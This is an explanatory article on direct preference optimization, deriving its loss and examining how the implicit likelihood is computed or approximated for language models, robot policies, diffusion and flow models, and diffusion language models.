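# How the implicit likelihood in direct preference optimization shapes what a model learns

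## What direct preference optimization does and where the likelihood enters

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a generative model, most often a language model, on comparisons between pairs of outputs. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Training then raises the probability of the picked answer relative to the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual procedure at the time for fitting language models to human judgments. In RLHF, developers first train a reward model, a second network that scores each answer's quality. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers with high scores. DPO needs neither step because it uses the probability that the language model already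 computes for a given answer, which statisticians call the answer's likelihood.

Language models compute that probability exactly, while diffusion models, the usual image generators, only approximate it. Some generators have no usable likelihood. The derivation of the DPO loss shows where these differences matter.

The first tests of DPO used language models of up to 6 billion parameters. On summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. When human raters compared the two methods directly, they preferred DPO's summary 58% of the time. As of 2026, DPO remains a training stage for several open models. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert names Olmo 3, SmolLM 3, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and Liquid AI's LFM2. DPO comes up much less at the frontier, and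 Lambert guesses this is because most laboratories there have the engineering resources for methods with higher peak performance.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes the training data as triples of a prompt $x$, a winning answer $y_w$ and a losing answer $y_l$. In the original method, the starting model writes both answers and people label them. According to Lambert's textbook chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, most popular datasets of this kind now come from a strong model that judges the outputs of other models.

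A triple records who won and nothing about by how much. To get from choices to quantities one needs a model of the rater, and DPO uses the one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives every output a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and makes the chance of a win depend on the difference between two rewards:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$$

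Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give each output a 50% chance of being preferred, while a difference of 1 gives the higher-reward output a 73% chance and a difference of 2.2 gives it a 90% chance. Adding the same constant to both rewards leaves these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of reward for a prompt. Because the rewards rank all outputs on a single scale, the model also cannot describe raters who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

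### Reward maximization with a penalty for drift

RLHF and DPO share a goal. Both look for a policy $\pi$ (the model, seen as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt) that earns high reward without moving far from a frozen starting model, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big(r(x,y)\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

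The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over outputs that the policy produces. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only near the outputs it was trained on, and without the penalty a policy tends to settle on a single high-reward answer.

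### From reward to likelihood

The derivation starts from the fact that this problem has an exact solution on paper. Fix a prompt, write the KL term as an average, divide by $\beta$ and flip the sign. Maximizing the objective is then the same as minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big(\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log q(y \mid x)\big), \qquad q(y \mid x) = e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

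This looks like a KL divergence between $\pi$ and $q$, except that $q$ does not sum to 1 over all outputs. Dividing it by its own sum, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, repairs that. The objective becomes a true KL divergence minus $\log Z(x)$, and $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is smallest, at zero, only when its two distributions are identical. So the optimal policy is

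$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies the reference policy's probability of each output by a factor that grows with the output's reward, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Nobody can use this formula directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible text.

The way round is to read the equation backwards. Write $h^*(x,y)$ for $\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the log of the factor by which the optimal policy changes the probability of output $y$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

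$$r(x,y) = \beta\, h^*(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term is still there, but it depends on the prompt alone. The winner and the loser answer the same prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference of their rewards, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. The chance that the winner wins is now a function of two probability ratios. Put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$, choose its parameters $\theta$ to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible, and the result is the DPO loss:

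$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big(\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\, h_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big), \qquad h_\theta = \log \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$$

Up to this point, $r(x,y)$ could be any function and $\pi$ any distribution. The loss replaces $r$ with the implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which a program can evaluate only if it can compute the likelihood, meaning the probability of a particular output under the model.

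Replacing the reward with $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ loses no generality. Rafailov and colleagues group reward functions into families whose members differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, which comparisons cannot reveal. They prove that each family contains exactly one member of this form. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, place this approach among older contrastive methods, which fit a distribution with an unknown normalizing constant by comparing candidates that share the constant; DPO is the case with two candidates.

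### What has to be true for the exchange to work

**A computable likelihood.** The loss requires $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ and its gradient for an output that the model may not have generated. A language model can compute both in one pass. It predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, and the log-probability is the sum of their logs. $Z(x)$ also cancels for outputs other than text. In *FestDPO* (2026), which extends DPO to generators that need only a few steps per output, $Z(x)$ is an integral instead of a sum and still cancels. But this removes only the normalizing constant of the *optimal* policy, so the likelihood of the model in training must still be computed.

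It is easy to work out what a wrong likelihood does. Suppose the program computes $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ plus some error $e(y)$, for both the policy and the reference. The quantity inside $\sigma$ then shifts by

$$\beta\Big(\big(e_\theta(y_w) - e_{\text{ref}}(y_w)\big) - \big(e_\theta(y_l) - e_{\text{ref}}(y_l)\big)\Big)$$

An error in the likelihood cancels if it is always the same for the policy and the reference model, or the same for the preferred and rejected responses. Any error that remains acts as a reward that didn't come from the raters.

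Direct preference optimization assumes that raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference in their rewards. If the choices are cyclic or depend on anything else, the loss still trains a model, but its minimum is no longer guaranteed to be the policy that maximizes the RLHF objective.

The derivation minimizes over all possible distributions, so it assumes that the policy can express the optimum. A real model can express only some distributions. A Gaussian policy, for instance, has one peak and cannot match an optimum with two. Within a restricted class of policies, the DPO loss and the KL-penalized objective may have different best policies.

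The reference policy must also give every output a probability above zero. If it gives an output zero probability, so does $\pi^*$, however high the output's reward.

### The gradient, and one pair in numbers

Since the reference is frozen, only the policy's two log-probabilities contribute to the gradient. For a single pair it is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\, w\, \big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big), \qquad w = \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)$$

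where $\hat r$ is the implicit reward. Each training step pushes the winner's log-probability up and the loser's down, with a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 that is large when the implicit rewards put the pair in the wrong order. The weight matters in practice: Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without it can make a language model degenerate.

Take a pair with these log-probabilities (natural logarithms, summed over tokens), and $\beta = 0.1$:

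| | Winner | Loser |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | −42.0 | −40.0 |
| Reference | −44.0 | −39.0 |
| Policy minus reference | +2.0 | −1.0 |

The preference gap is $2.0 - (-1.0) = 3.0$. Multiplied by $\beta$ it is 0.3, and the rest follows:

- The chance of the observed choice under the model is $\sigma(0.3) = 0.574$.
- The loss is $-\log 0.574 = 0.554$.
- The gradient weight is $\sigma(-0.3) = 0.426$, which $\beta$ scales down to a factor of 0.043.

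At the start of training, the policy and reference are the same model, so every pair has a gap of 0, a loss of 0.693 and a weight of 0.5. This pair has since moved a little in the right direction. If its gap reached 30, its weight would fall to 0.047 and it would hardly affect training.

The policy still makes the loser about seven times as probable as the winner, but DPO counts the pair as correctly ordered because the reference made the loser about 148 times as probable. The implicit reward measures change from the reference, so it is a poor guide to which answer the model would produce. The loss also doesn't determine whether each answer's probability rises or falls. It would be the same if the winner's log-probability had fallen by 2 and the loser's by 5, which is how likelihood displacement can occur.

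### What beta does

The smaller $\beta$ is, the further the policy can move from the reference. Suppose raters choose the winner 90% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of $\log 9$, or about 2.2. To match this, the policy has to raise the odds of the winner against the loser, relative to the reference, by a factor of $9^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.5$ that is a factor of 81. With $\beta = 0.1$ it is about 3.5 billion, a preference gap of 22. Spread over 200 tokens, that gap is only about 0.11 per token, but in a short answer the change per token is much larger.

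Rafailov and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization, and they note that they did not meaningfully tune it. In reinforcement learning, developers can adjust the penalty during training. Lambert points out that DPO doesn't allow this, because the dataset and $\beta$ together determine the solution that training moves toward, and therefore how far that solution is from the reference model. The best value of $\beta$ therefore depends on the model and the data.

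### The triplet loss and what it has in common with DPO

A loss that pulls one thing closer and pushes another away is familiar from metric learning, the branch of machine learning that trains representations so that distances between items reflect a chosen notion of similarity. The standard example is face recognition. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained a network to turn each photograph of a face into a list of 128 numbers, a point in space. Their training examples were triplets: an anchor photograph, a positive (the same person) and a negative (somebody else). Write $d_+$ for the squared distance from anchor to positive and $d_-$ for the squared distance from anchor to negative. The triplet loss is

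$$\max\big(0,\; d_+ - d_- + \alpha\big)$$

The margin $\alpha$, set to 0.2 here, is how much farther away the negative must be than the positive. With $d_+ = 0.5$ and $d_- = 0.6$, the loss is 0.1, so the triplet still affects training. If $d_-$ increases to 0.9, the loss is zero and the triplet no longer has any effect.

*In Defense of the Triplet Loss for Person Re-Identification* (Hermans, Beyer and Leibe, 2017), a paper on matching pictures of the same person, replaced this hard cut-off with a smooth curve, $\log(1 + e^{d_+ - d_-})$. Since $-\log \sigma(u) = \log(1 + e^{-u})$, this is exactly the DPO loss when the difference in implicit rewards, $u$, replaces $d_- - d_+$.

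| Triplet loss | Preference training |
|---|---|
| Anchor | The policy's output for the prompt |
| Positive | Winner |
| Negative | Loser |
| Distance from the anchor | Minus the implicit reward |
| Margin | None in standard DPO |

With the hard cut-off, many triplets stop contributing to training. *Comparing Contrastive and Triplet Loss* (2025) reports that only 38% of triplets were still active at epoch 100, compared with 65% of examples under contrastive loss, which treats pairs separately. Triplet loss made fewer but larger updates, with an average gradient norm of 0.27 compared with 0.12 for contrastive loss. DPO is unlikely to show the same pattern, because its smooth logistic curve gives every pair some weight, however small.

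The correspondence in the table is also less exact than the algebra suggests. An anchor is a single point, whereas a policy is a distribution over outputs. A negative log-probability is not generally a distance, although with a Gaussian likelihood it reduces to a squared distance plus a constant. Probabilities must also sum to 1, so raising the probability of one output lowers the total probability of the others, while distances have no such constraint.

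*Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) adds an explicit triplet loss to a version of DPO that weights tokens by importance. The anchor is a fresh response that the policy generates during training, the positive is the preferred response, and the negative is the rejected one.

The main difference is what training can move. Schroff and colleagues, like Hermans and colleagues, pass all three pictures through the network they are training, so a single update can shift the anchor, the positive and the negative together. It can even shrink them all onto one point, which Schroff and colleagues saw when they trained on the hardest negatives. In preference training, the winning and losing texts are fixed data, so an update changes only the policy. If the distances come from a fixed feature space, the two texts also keep their positions relative to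 each other, so they cannot collapse onto one point. The method of Yang and colleagues falls in between, because it locates each fixed text by the policy's own log-probability ratios, which change with every update.

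## Working out which likelihood the loss assumes

DPO needs a log-probability for each output, and how a program computes it depends on the type of model. Some programs compute the actual log-probability, while others substitute a squared error, often under the same variable name. The difference matters because any approximation error that doesn't cancel in the loss acts as an extra reward that didn't come from the raters.

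The assumed likelihood can be worked out from the score, which is the number the program computes inside the logistic function for one output under one model. The likelihood is the probability distribution whose logarithm equals the score, apart from any added constant that cancels in the preference gap. A constant factor makes no difference either, because $\beta$ absorbs it. For example, twice the log-probability with $\beta = 0.1$ gives the same loss as the log-probability itself with $\beta = 0.2$.

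### Language models: a sum over tokens

For an ordinary language model, the score can be computed exactly as the sum of the log-probabilities of the $|y|$ tokens in an answer $y$. Every term is zero or negative, so long answers have low log-probabilities. Subtracting the reference policy's value removes most of that effect, but the *changes* from the reference still add up over tokens. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.05 nats (the unit of natural logarithms), which makes each token about 5% more probable. This adds 1 nat over 20 tokens and 10 nats over 200. If the winner is the 200-token answer and the loser the 20-token one, the preference gap is 9. With $\beta = 0.1$, the probability the model assigns to the observed choice rises from 50% to 71%, although the policy has learned nothing about what makes the answer better.

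Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, measured how DPO changes the length of a model's answers. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two sets of human preferences. In the dialogue set, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In the summary set, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. After DPO, the models' answers were about twice as long on average, far outside the range of lengths in the data. Smaller $\beta$ gave longer answers.

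A rough calculation shows how a bias of four tokens could double the length. Suppose a model stops with the same small probability after every token, its answers average 78 tokens, and training can change only the stopping probability. Suppose also that the two lengths in a pair are independent, with the averages and spreads of the dialogue data. Lowering the stopping probability makes every continuing token slightly more probable and the final stop less probable. Both answers stop once, so the change in the stop's log probability cancels, and only the difference in length affects the loss. With $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO loss is lowest when each continuing token has gained about 0.007 nats, which raises the average length to about 170 tokens. With $\beta = 0.5$, it rises only to about 87. Real models do not stop at random like this, but the calculation suggests that a slight preference for longer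 answers in the data, divided by a small $\beta$, may be enough to double the length without any fault in the likelihood.

Park and colleagues keep the likelihood and change the reward. They subtract a penalty of $\alpha$ per token from the reward in the RLHF objective and repeat the DPO derivation, which adds $\alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)$ inside the logistic function. When the preferred response is longer, this term raises the modeled probability of the preference, so the pair gets a smaller gradient weight. Models trained this way with a small $\beta$ matched the average length of runs with $\beta = 0.5$, and their win rates were close to 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries. The judge was GPT-4, which tends to favor long answers, so comparing models at equal length is fairer.

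SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference policy, changes the score itself. It divides the log-probability by the number of tokens (and adds a target margin):

$$s(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|} \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

With averaging, a shift of 0.05 nats per token adds 0.05 to the score at any length. The sum and the average can also rank the same two answers differently. A 20-token answer at −1.0 nats per token sums to −20, while a 200-token answer at −0.8 sums to −160, so the short answer is far more probable but the long one has the higher average. Averaging also makes each token in the 20-token answer count ten times as much in the gradient as one in the 200-token answer.

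SimPO's average log-probability per token is not the log-probability of an answer under any distribution. Raising $e$ to the power of this average gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which doesn't shrink as answers get longer, while the number of possible answers grows exponentially. The total over all answers is therefore infinite. SimPO can still be a good method, but the argument that ties DPO to the KL-penalized objective doesn't cover it. Averaging also doesn't remove the raters' own preference for longer answers, so a model can still learn whatever habits make answers long.

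### Continuous actions: a squared distance

A robot's action is a list of numbers, such as how far to move the gripper in each direction. A common policy takes the state $s$, predicts one action $\mu_\theta(s)$ and places a Gaussian distribution around it. With $d$ numbers per action and a fixed variance $v$ for each,

$$\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = -\frac{\lVert a - \mu_\theta(s) \rVert^2}{2v} - \frac{d}{2}\log(2\pi v)$$

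The last term, where $\pi$ is the number 3.14, is the same for every action, so it cancels between winner and loser. This leaves a negative squared distance from the predicted action. A loss that compares squared distances therefore assumes a Gaussian with fixed variance, even if its code doesn't compute any probabilities. We can't recover the variance from such a loss, because $\beta$ and $v$ affect it only through the ratio $\beta/v$.

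This likelihood limits the rewards that DPO can represent. Subtract the reference policy's log-probability, with the same variance and prediction $\mu_{\text{ref}}$, and the terms in $\lVert a \rVert^2$ cancel:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = \frac{\beta}{v}\,\big(\mu_\theta(s) - \mu_{\text{ref}}(s)\big)\cdot a + \text{a constant for the state}$$

The implicit reward is linear in the action, so it can favor pushing harder but can't favor a medium force over both weaker and stronger ones. In an example with the loser at 0, the winner at 1, $v = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the prediction starts at 0.5. If raters choose the winner 90% of the time, the loss is lowest when the prediction has moved by $2.2\,v/\beta = 2.2$, to 2.7, which is well past the winner. If they choose the winner every time, the loss has no minimum and the prediction can keep moving away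 indefinitely.

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) applies this kind of score to whole segments of behavior, each a series of states and actions. It assumes that raters comparing two segments prefer the one with less regret, meaning the one closer to optimal behavior. The usual assumption is that they prefer the one with more total reward. If two segments both fail to reach a goal and earn nothing, a rater will still prefer the one that moved toward it.

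In the version of reinforcement learning that they use, which rewards a policy for staying random, an action's advantage over optimal behavior equals $\alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$. Here $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy and $\alpha$ sets the value of randomness. They put the trainable policy in its place, so a segment's score is

$$\alpha \sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $\gamma$ discounts later steps. DPO is the special case of one-step segments that start from the same state, once the objective includes a reference policy. The main version of contrastive preference learning has no reference.

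For MetaWorld, a set of simulated robot tasks, Hejna and colleagues fixed the variance and computed each log-probability as $-\lVert \mu_\theta(s) - a \rVert^2$. A segment had 64 steps, so its score was a sum of 64 negative squared distances. The winner's distances can't fall below zero, but the policy can keep lowering the loss by increasing the loser's distances, which have no upper limit. The problem also affects non-Gaussian policies. Hejna and colleagues give an example with three actions in which raters compare only the first two and like them equally. A policy with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0 has the same loss as one with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, although the second policy mostly takes an action that nobody judged.

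Multiplying the loser's score by a number below 1, usually 0.5, favors policies that keep the actions in the data probable. It also stops the Gaussian's constant term from canceling, because at 0.5 the winner's score includes all of the constant and the loser's includes half. Leaving the constant out, as the squared-distance formula does, then shifts every comparison by a fixed amount.

With state measurements as input, the method beat its main rival, which learns a reward and then runs reinforcement learning, on five of six simulated MetaWorld tasks. With images as input, it trained 1.6 times as fast with less than a quarter of the parameters. But a trained model generated the preference labels for these tasks by estimating regret, and the method assumes that preferences depend on regret. Results were mixed with 100 or 500 human comparisons on four walking and hopping datasets. The method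 scored 109.1 against 88.6 on one hopping dataset and 48.3 against 71.6 on one walking dataset.

For the human comparisons, Hejna and colleagues let the policy learn a variance for each part of the action. The score is a negative weighted squared distance, minus a term that grows with the log of the variance. If the prediction is already closer to the winner, training can also widen the gap by shrinking the variance, which multiplies the difference in squared distances without moving the prediction.

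### Diffusion and flow models: a difference of denoising errors

A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise in steps. In training, a program adds Gaussian noise of known strength to a real image, and a network learns to predict that noise. To generate, the model starts from pure noise $x_T$ and repeats a denoising step until it reaches a clean image $x_0$. Each step has a Gaussian distribution that is easy to evaluate. The probability of the finished image is not, because many paths lead to the same image and the total is an integral over all of them:

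$$p_\theta(x_0 \mid c) = \int p_\theta(x_0, x_1, \dots, x_T \mid c)\; dx_1 \cdots dx_T$$

Here $c$ is the prompt. The standard method for avoiding this integral is Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues published in 2024. It takes four steps to get from the DPO loss to something a program can compute.

1. **Score paths instead of images.** As the survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) describes, Diffusion-DPO defines its objective over the entire path from noise to image. The log-probability of a path is a sum over denoising steps, much as the log-probability of a text is a sum over tokens. The data contain only finished images, so the loss needs an average over the paths that could have produced each one.
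2. **Move the average outside the loss.** The function $-\log \sigma$ is convex, so its value at an average is never more than the average of its values (Jensen's inequality). *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) explains that this gives an upper bound on the path loss. Training can then pick one noise level at a time.
3. **Make the noisy images by adding noise.** Sampling the model's own paths backward from a finished image is not feasible. Diffusion-DPO adds fresh noise to the winner and the loser instead, as in ordinary diffusion training.
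4. **Replace each step's log-probability with a squared error.** A denoising step is a Gaussian with known variance, so its log-probability is a negative squared distance plus a constant, as for the robot. Rescaling turns this into the error in the predicted noise.

Write $e_\theta^w = \lVert \epsilon^w - \epsilon_\theta(x_t^w, t, c) \rVert^2$ for the policy's error on the noise $\epsilon^w$ added to the winner, and likewise for the loser and for the reference. The loss is

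$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\Big(\log \sigma\big(-\beta\, T\, \omega_t\, \big((e_\theta^w - e_{\text{ref}}^w) - (e_\theta^l - e_{\text{ref}}^l)\big)\big)\Big)$$

where $\omega_t$ is a weight for the noise level. The loss falls when the policy denoises the winner better than the reference does, or denoises the loser worse.

Jensen's bound is tight only if the preference gap is the same at every noise level. Suppose a pair has a scaled gap of 4 at one level and −2 at another. The average gap is 1, which gives a loss of 0.31, but the average of the two losses is 1.07, nearly all of it from the level where the model has the order wrong. Training therefore pushes the model toward the right order at every noise level, even when the rater cared only about composition, which the model settles early, or only about fine texture, which it settles late.

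The third move introduces another error, because adding noise to an image gives the right paths only if the model's denoising exactly reverses the noising. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* describes an alternative, D3PO, which takes the noisy images from the model's own generation process.

With the proper weights, the negative of the weighted sum of squared errors is, up to a constant, only a lower bound on the image's log-likelihood. The difference between the policy's bound and the reference's can therefore be higher or lower than the true difference in log-likelihood. The two models are identical at the start of training, so the gaps between their bounds and their log-likelihoods cancel, but they cancel less well as the policy moves away from the reference. If $\omega_t$ is constant, as in much diffusion training, the sum no longer gives even that bound.

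The loss depends only on differences between errors, so training can also reduce the loss while the winner's error rises, which is another form of likelihood displacement. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) reports that penalizing the loser too strongly can raise the winner's error as well.

Flow models use nearly the same substitution. In the common rectified flow version, training mixes noise $A^0$ with a real output $A^1$ along a straight line, $A^\tau = (1-\tau)A^0 + \tau A^1$, and a network learns the velocity $A^1 - A^0$. Preference training uses the squared velocity error where Diffusion-DPO uses the squared noise error. Subtracting $\tau$ times the velocity from $A^\tau$ recovers the noise, so a velocity error is the implied noise error divided by $\tau$. The flow loss is therefore the diffusion loss with different weights on the noise levels, and it relies on the same approximations.

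Robotics researchers now use both forms. *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (Luu, Ton and colleagues, 2026) starts from a contrastive preference loss with a reference policy and replaces its log-likelihood ratios with differences in noise or velocity error, summed over a segment. The paper applies this loss to GR00T N1.7, a 3-billion-parameter model that turns images and instructions into robot actions. On ten simulated household tasks, the average success rate rose from 50.5% to 72.1%. Ordinary training on demonstrations and successful attempts reached 64.8%, but it used a success signal that the preference method did not.

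Software labeled the pairs, without human raters, by measuring how far each segment advanced along a few expert demonstrations. The gains show that differences in error can be a good training signal, but they don't show that these differences track the likelihood, because the experiments never compare the two. For GR00T, Luu and colleagues also clipped each term at 0.2 and gave the losing segment a weight of 0.25. Both changes limit the effect of any single large error and move the score further from a log-likelihood ratio.

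### Diffusion language models: a bound estimated by sampling

Some language models, such as LLaDA, generate text by diffusion. Masks play the part of noise: the model starts from a fully masked answer and fills in tokens over several steps, in no fixed order. A product of next-token probabilities no longer describes the answer, and computing its exact probability is again out of reach. Tang, Dolga and colleagues (2025), in *wd1*, describe the usual substitute, a lower bound that averages over random amounts of masking:

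$$\log \pi(y \mid x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\Big(\frac{1}{t} \sum_{k\ \text{masked}} \log \pi(y_k \mid \tilde y_t, x)\Big)$$

Here $y_k$ is the answer's $k$-th token. A program draws $t$ between 0 and 1, masks each token with probability $t$ to get $\tilde y_t$, and adds up the log-probabilities of the masked tokens. Dividing the sum by $t$ compensates for the tokens it did not mask.

An estimate from one random masking can be far from the average. Suppose 10% of a 100-token answer is masked. The visible words make most of the hidden ones easy to predict, so the ten hidden tokens might average −0.5 nats each. Their sum, scaled up by ten, gives an estimate of −50 nats. If the whole answer is masked, the model has only the prompt to go on, so the average might be −3 nats per token, which gives −300. These two estimates for the same answer and model differ by 250 nats, while the preference gap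 that DPO is meant to measure may be 5 or 10.

Tang and colleagues note that an accurate estimate needs many draws, which makes training slow. An earlier method, d1, always masks the whole answer and evaluates it once. This removes the randomness in $t$ but introduces bias, because the model predicts each token with all the others masked.

Their paper concerns reinforcement learning, where the loss contains ratios of probabilities. Each ratio is the exponential of the difference between two estimated log-likelihoods, so errors in the estimates grow exponentially. Tang and colleagues' method, wd1, avoids ratios and needs only one likelihood estimate per answer. It reached 76.4% on Sudoku puzzles, 58.8 points above d1. However, wd1 also penalizes poor answers differently, so removing the ratios may not account for the whole gain.

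DPO takes logarithms of the estimates, which makes the problem milder, but the noise still doesn't average out. Suppose a pair has a true scaled gap of 2.2, and noise moves it up or down by 2 with equal chance. The correct gradient weight is 0.10, but the two noisy weights are 0.45 and 0.015, which average 0.23. A pair that the policy already orders well therefore gets more than twice the weight it should. The same noise also raises the expected loss, for example from 0.69 to 1.13 when the true gap is zero.

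More draws reduce this problem. Using the same masks for the policy and the reference also helps, because much of the error is then common to both and cancels. Luu and colleagues share noise between their two models in the same way. But many DPO programs save time by computing the reference policy's log-probabilities once, before training. To share masks in a diffusion language model, such a program would also have to store them and reuse them.

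### The same loss from a different assumption

A loss reveals its score, but it doesn't reveal the reasoning that led to it. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, make this point by deriving DPO from an assumption that has nothing to do with rewards. For each pair, take the loser's probability divided by the winner's, under the policy and under the reference, and raise both to the power $\beta/2$:

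$$\xi_\theta = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)^{\beta/2}}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)^{\beta/2}}, \qquad \xi_{\text{ref}} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)^{\beta/2}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)^{\beta/2}}$$

Now pretend that both numbers are independent draws from a Gaussian with mean zero and the same unknown variance $g$, which can differ from pair to pair. Apart from constants, their negative log-likelihood is

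$$\frac{\xi_\theta^2 + \xi_{\text{ref}}^2}{2g} + \log g$$

This is smallest at $g = (\xi_\theta^2 + \xi_{\text{ref}}^2)/2$. Putting that value back leaves $\log(\xi_\theta^2 + \xi_{\text{ref}}^2)$ plus a constant. The reference is frozen, so subtracting $\log \xi_{\text{ref}}^2$ changes nothing that training can affect, and the result is

$$\log\left(1 + \frac{\xi_\theta^2}{\xi_{\text{ref}}^2}\right) = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h_\theta(x, y_w) - \beta\, h_\theta(x, y_l)\big)$$

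which is the DPO loss exactly. The shared variance is what brings the reference in: a pair that the reference already gets badly wrong has a large variance, and the policy's ratio then matters less.

Ratios of probabilities are always positive, so they can't have a Gaussian distribution around zero. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that preference data are not really Gaussian, but they argue that how a loss behaves in use matters more than the assumption behind it. They support this with a small experiment on three possible responses. Without further constraints, DPO and the KL-penalized objective gave nearly the same policy. When the team added the same weight penalty (a routine measure against overfitting) to both, the two policies moved apart as the penalty grew.

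The Gaussian here describes ratios of probabilities, whereas the robot's Gaussian describes actions. The derivation still needs $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ as an input, so it offers no way around an intractable likelihood. A program must still compute one of these scores:

| Model type | Assumed likelihood | Score for one output | Relation to the true log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, DPO | Product of token probabilities | Sum of token log-probabilities | Exact |
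| Language model, SimPO | None that sums to 1 over answers | Average token log-probability | Exact value divided by length |
| Continuous actions, fixed variance | Gaussian around the predicted action | Negative squared distance | Exact up to a constant and a scale |
| Continuous actions, learned variance | Gaussian whose width the policy also predicts | Negative weighted squared distance, minus a log-variance term | Exact up to a constant |
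| Diffusion model | Gaussian at each denoising step | Negative squared noise error | Approximate, from a bound |
| Flow model | Same as diffusion, with other weights on the noise levels | Negative squared velocity error | Approximate |
| Diffusion language model | Token probabilities given a partly masked answer | Weighted log-probability of the masked tokens | Lower bound, estimated with noise |

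## Replacing the likelihood with a distance between outputs

Many fast image generators and robot controllers are deterministic, so they compute only one output for a given prompt and starting noise. That output has all of the probability, and any other output has a log-probability of minus infinity. If the model produced neither the winner nor the loser, the DPO loss is undefined.

Averaging over the starting noise gives a distribution over outputs. But computing the probability of one image requires finding every starting noise that produces it, which is infeasible for most of these generators.

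Kim, Choi and Han (2026), in *D2PO*, replace the single point with a smooth hill around it. They use an energy-based model, which gives every output an energy and makes its probability proportional to the exponential of minus that energy. The energy here is a distance $d$ from the model's output $m$:

$$\tilde\pi(y \mid m) = \frac{1}{C(m)}\, e^{-\alpha\, d(y,\, m)}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how steeply the hill falls, and $C(m)$ is the total that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Nobody can compute $C(m)$ for images, but it disappears when the loss compares two candidates:

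$$\log \tilde\pi(y_w \mid m) - \log \tilde\pi(y_l \mid m) = \alpha\big(d(y_l, m) - d(y_w, m)\big)$$

The score is now a negative distance, and $\beta$ absorbs $\alpha$. A squared distance gives the Gaussian distribution of a robot policy with fixed variance, and other distances give other distributions.

### When the constant cancels

$C(m)$ cancels if the program runs the generator once, with one prompt and one noise sample, and measures the distances to both the winner and the loser from that output. The images that raters judged can come from any source, including another model.

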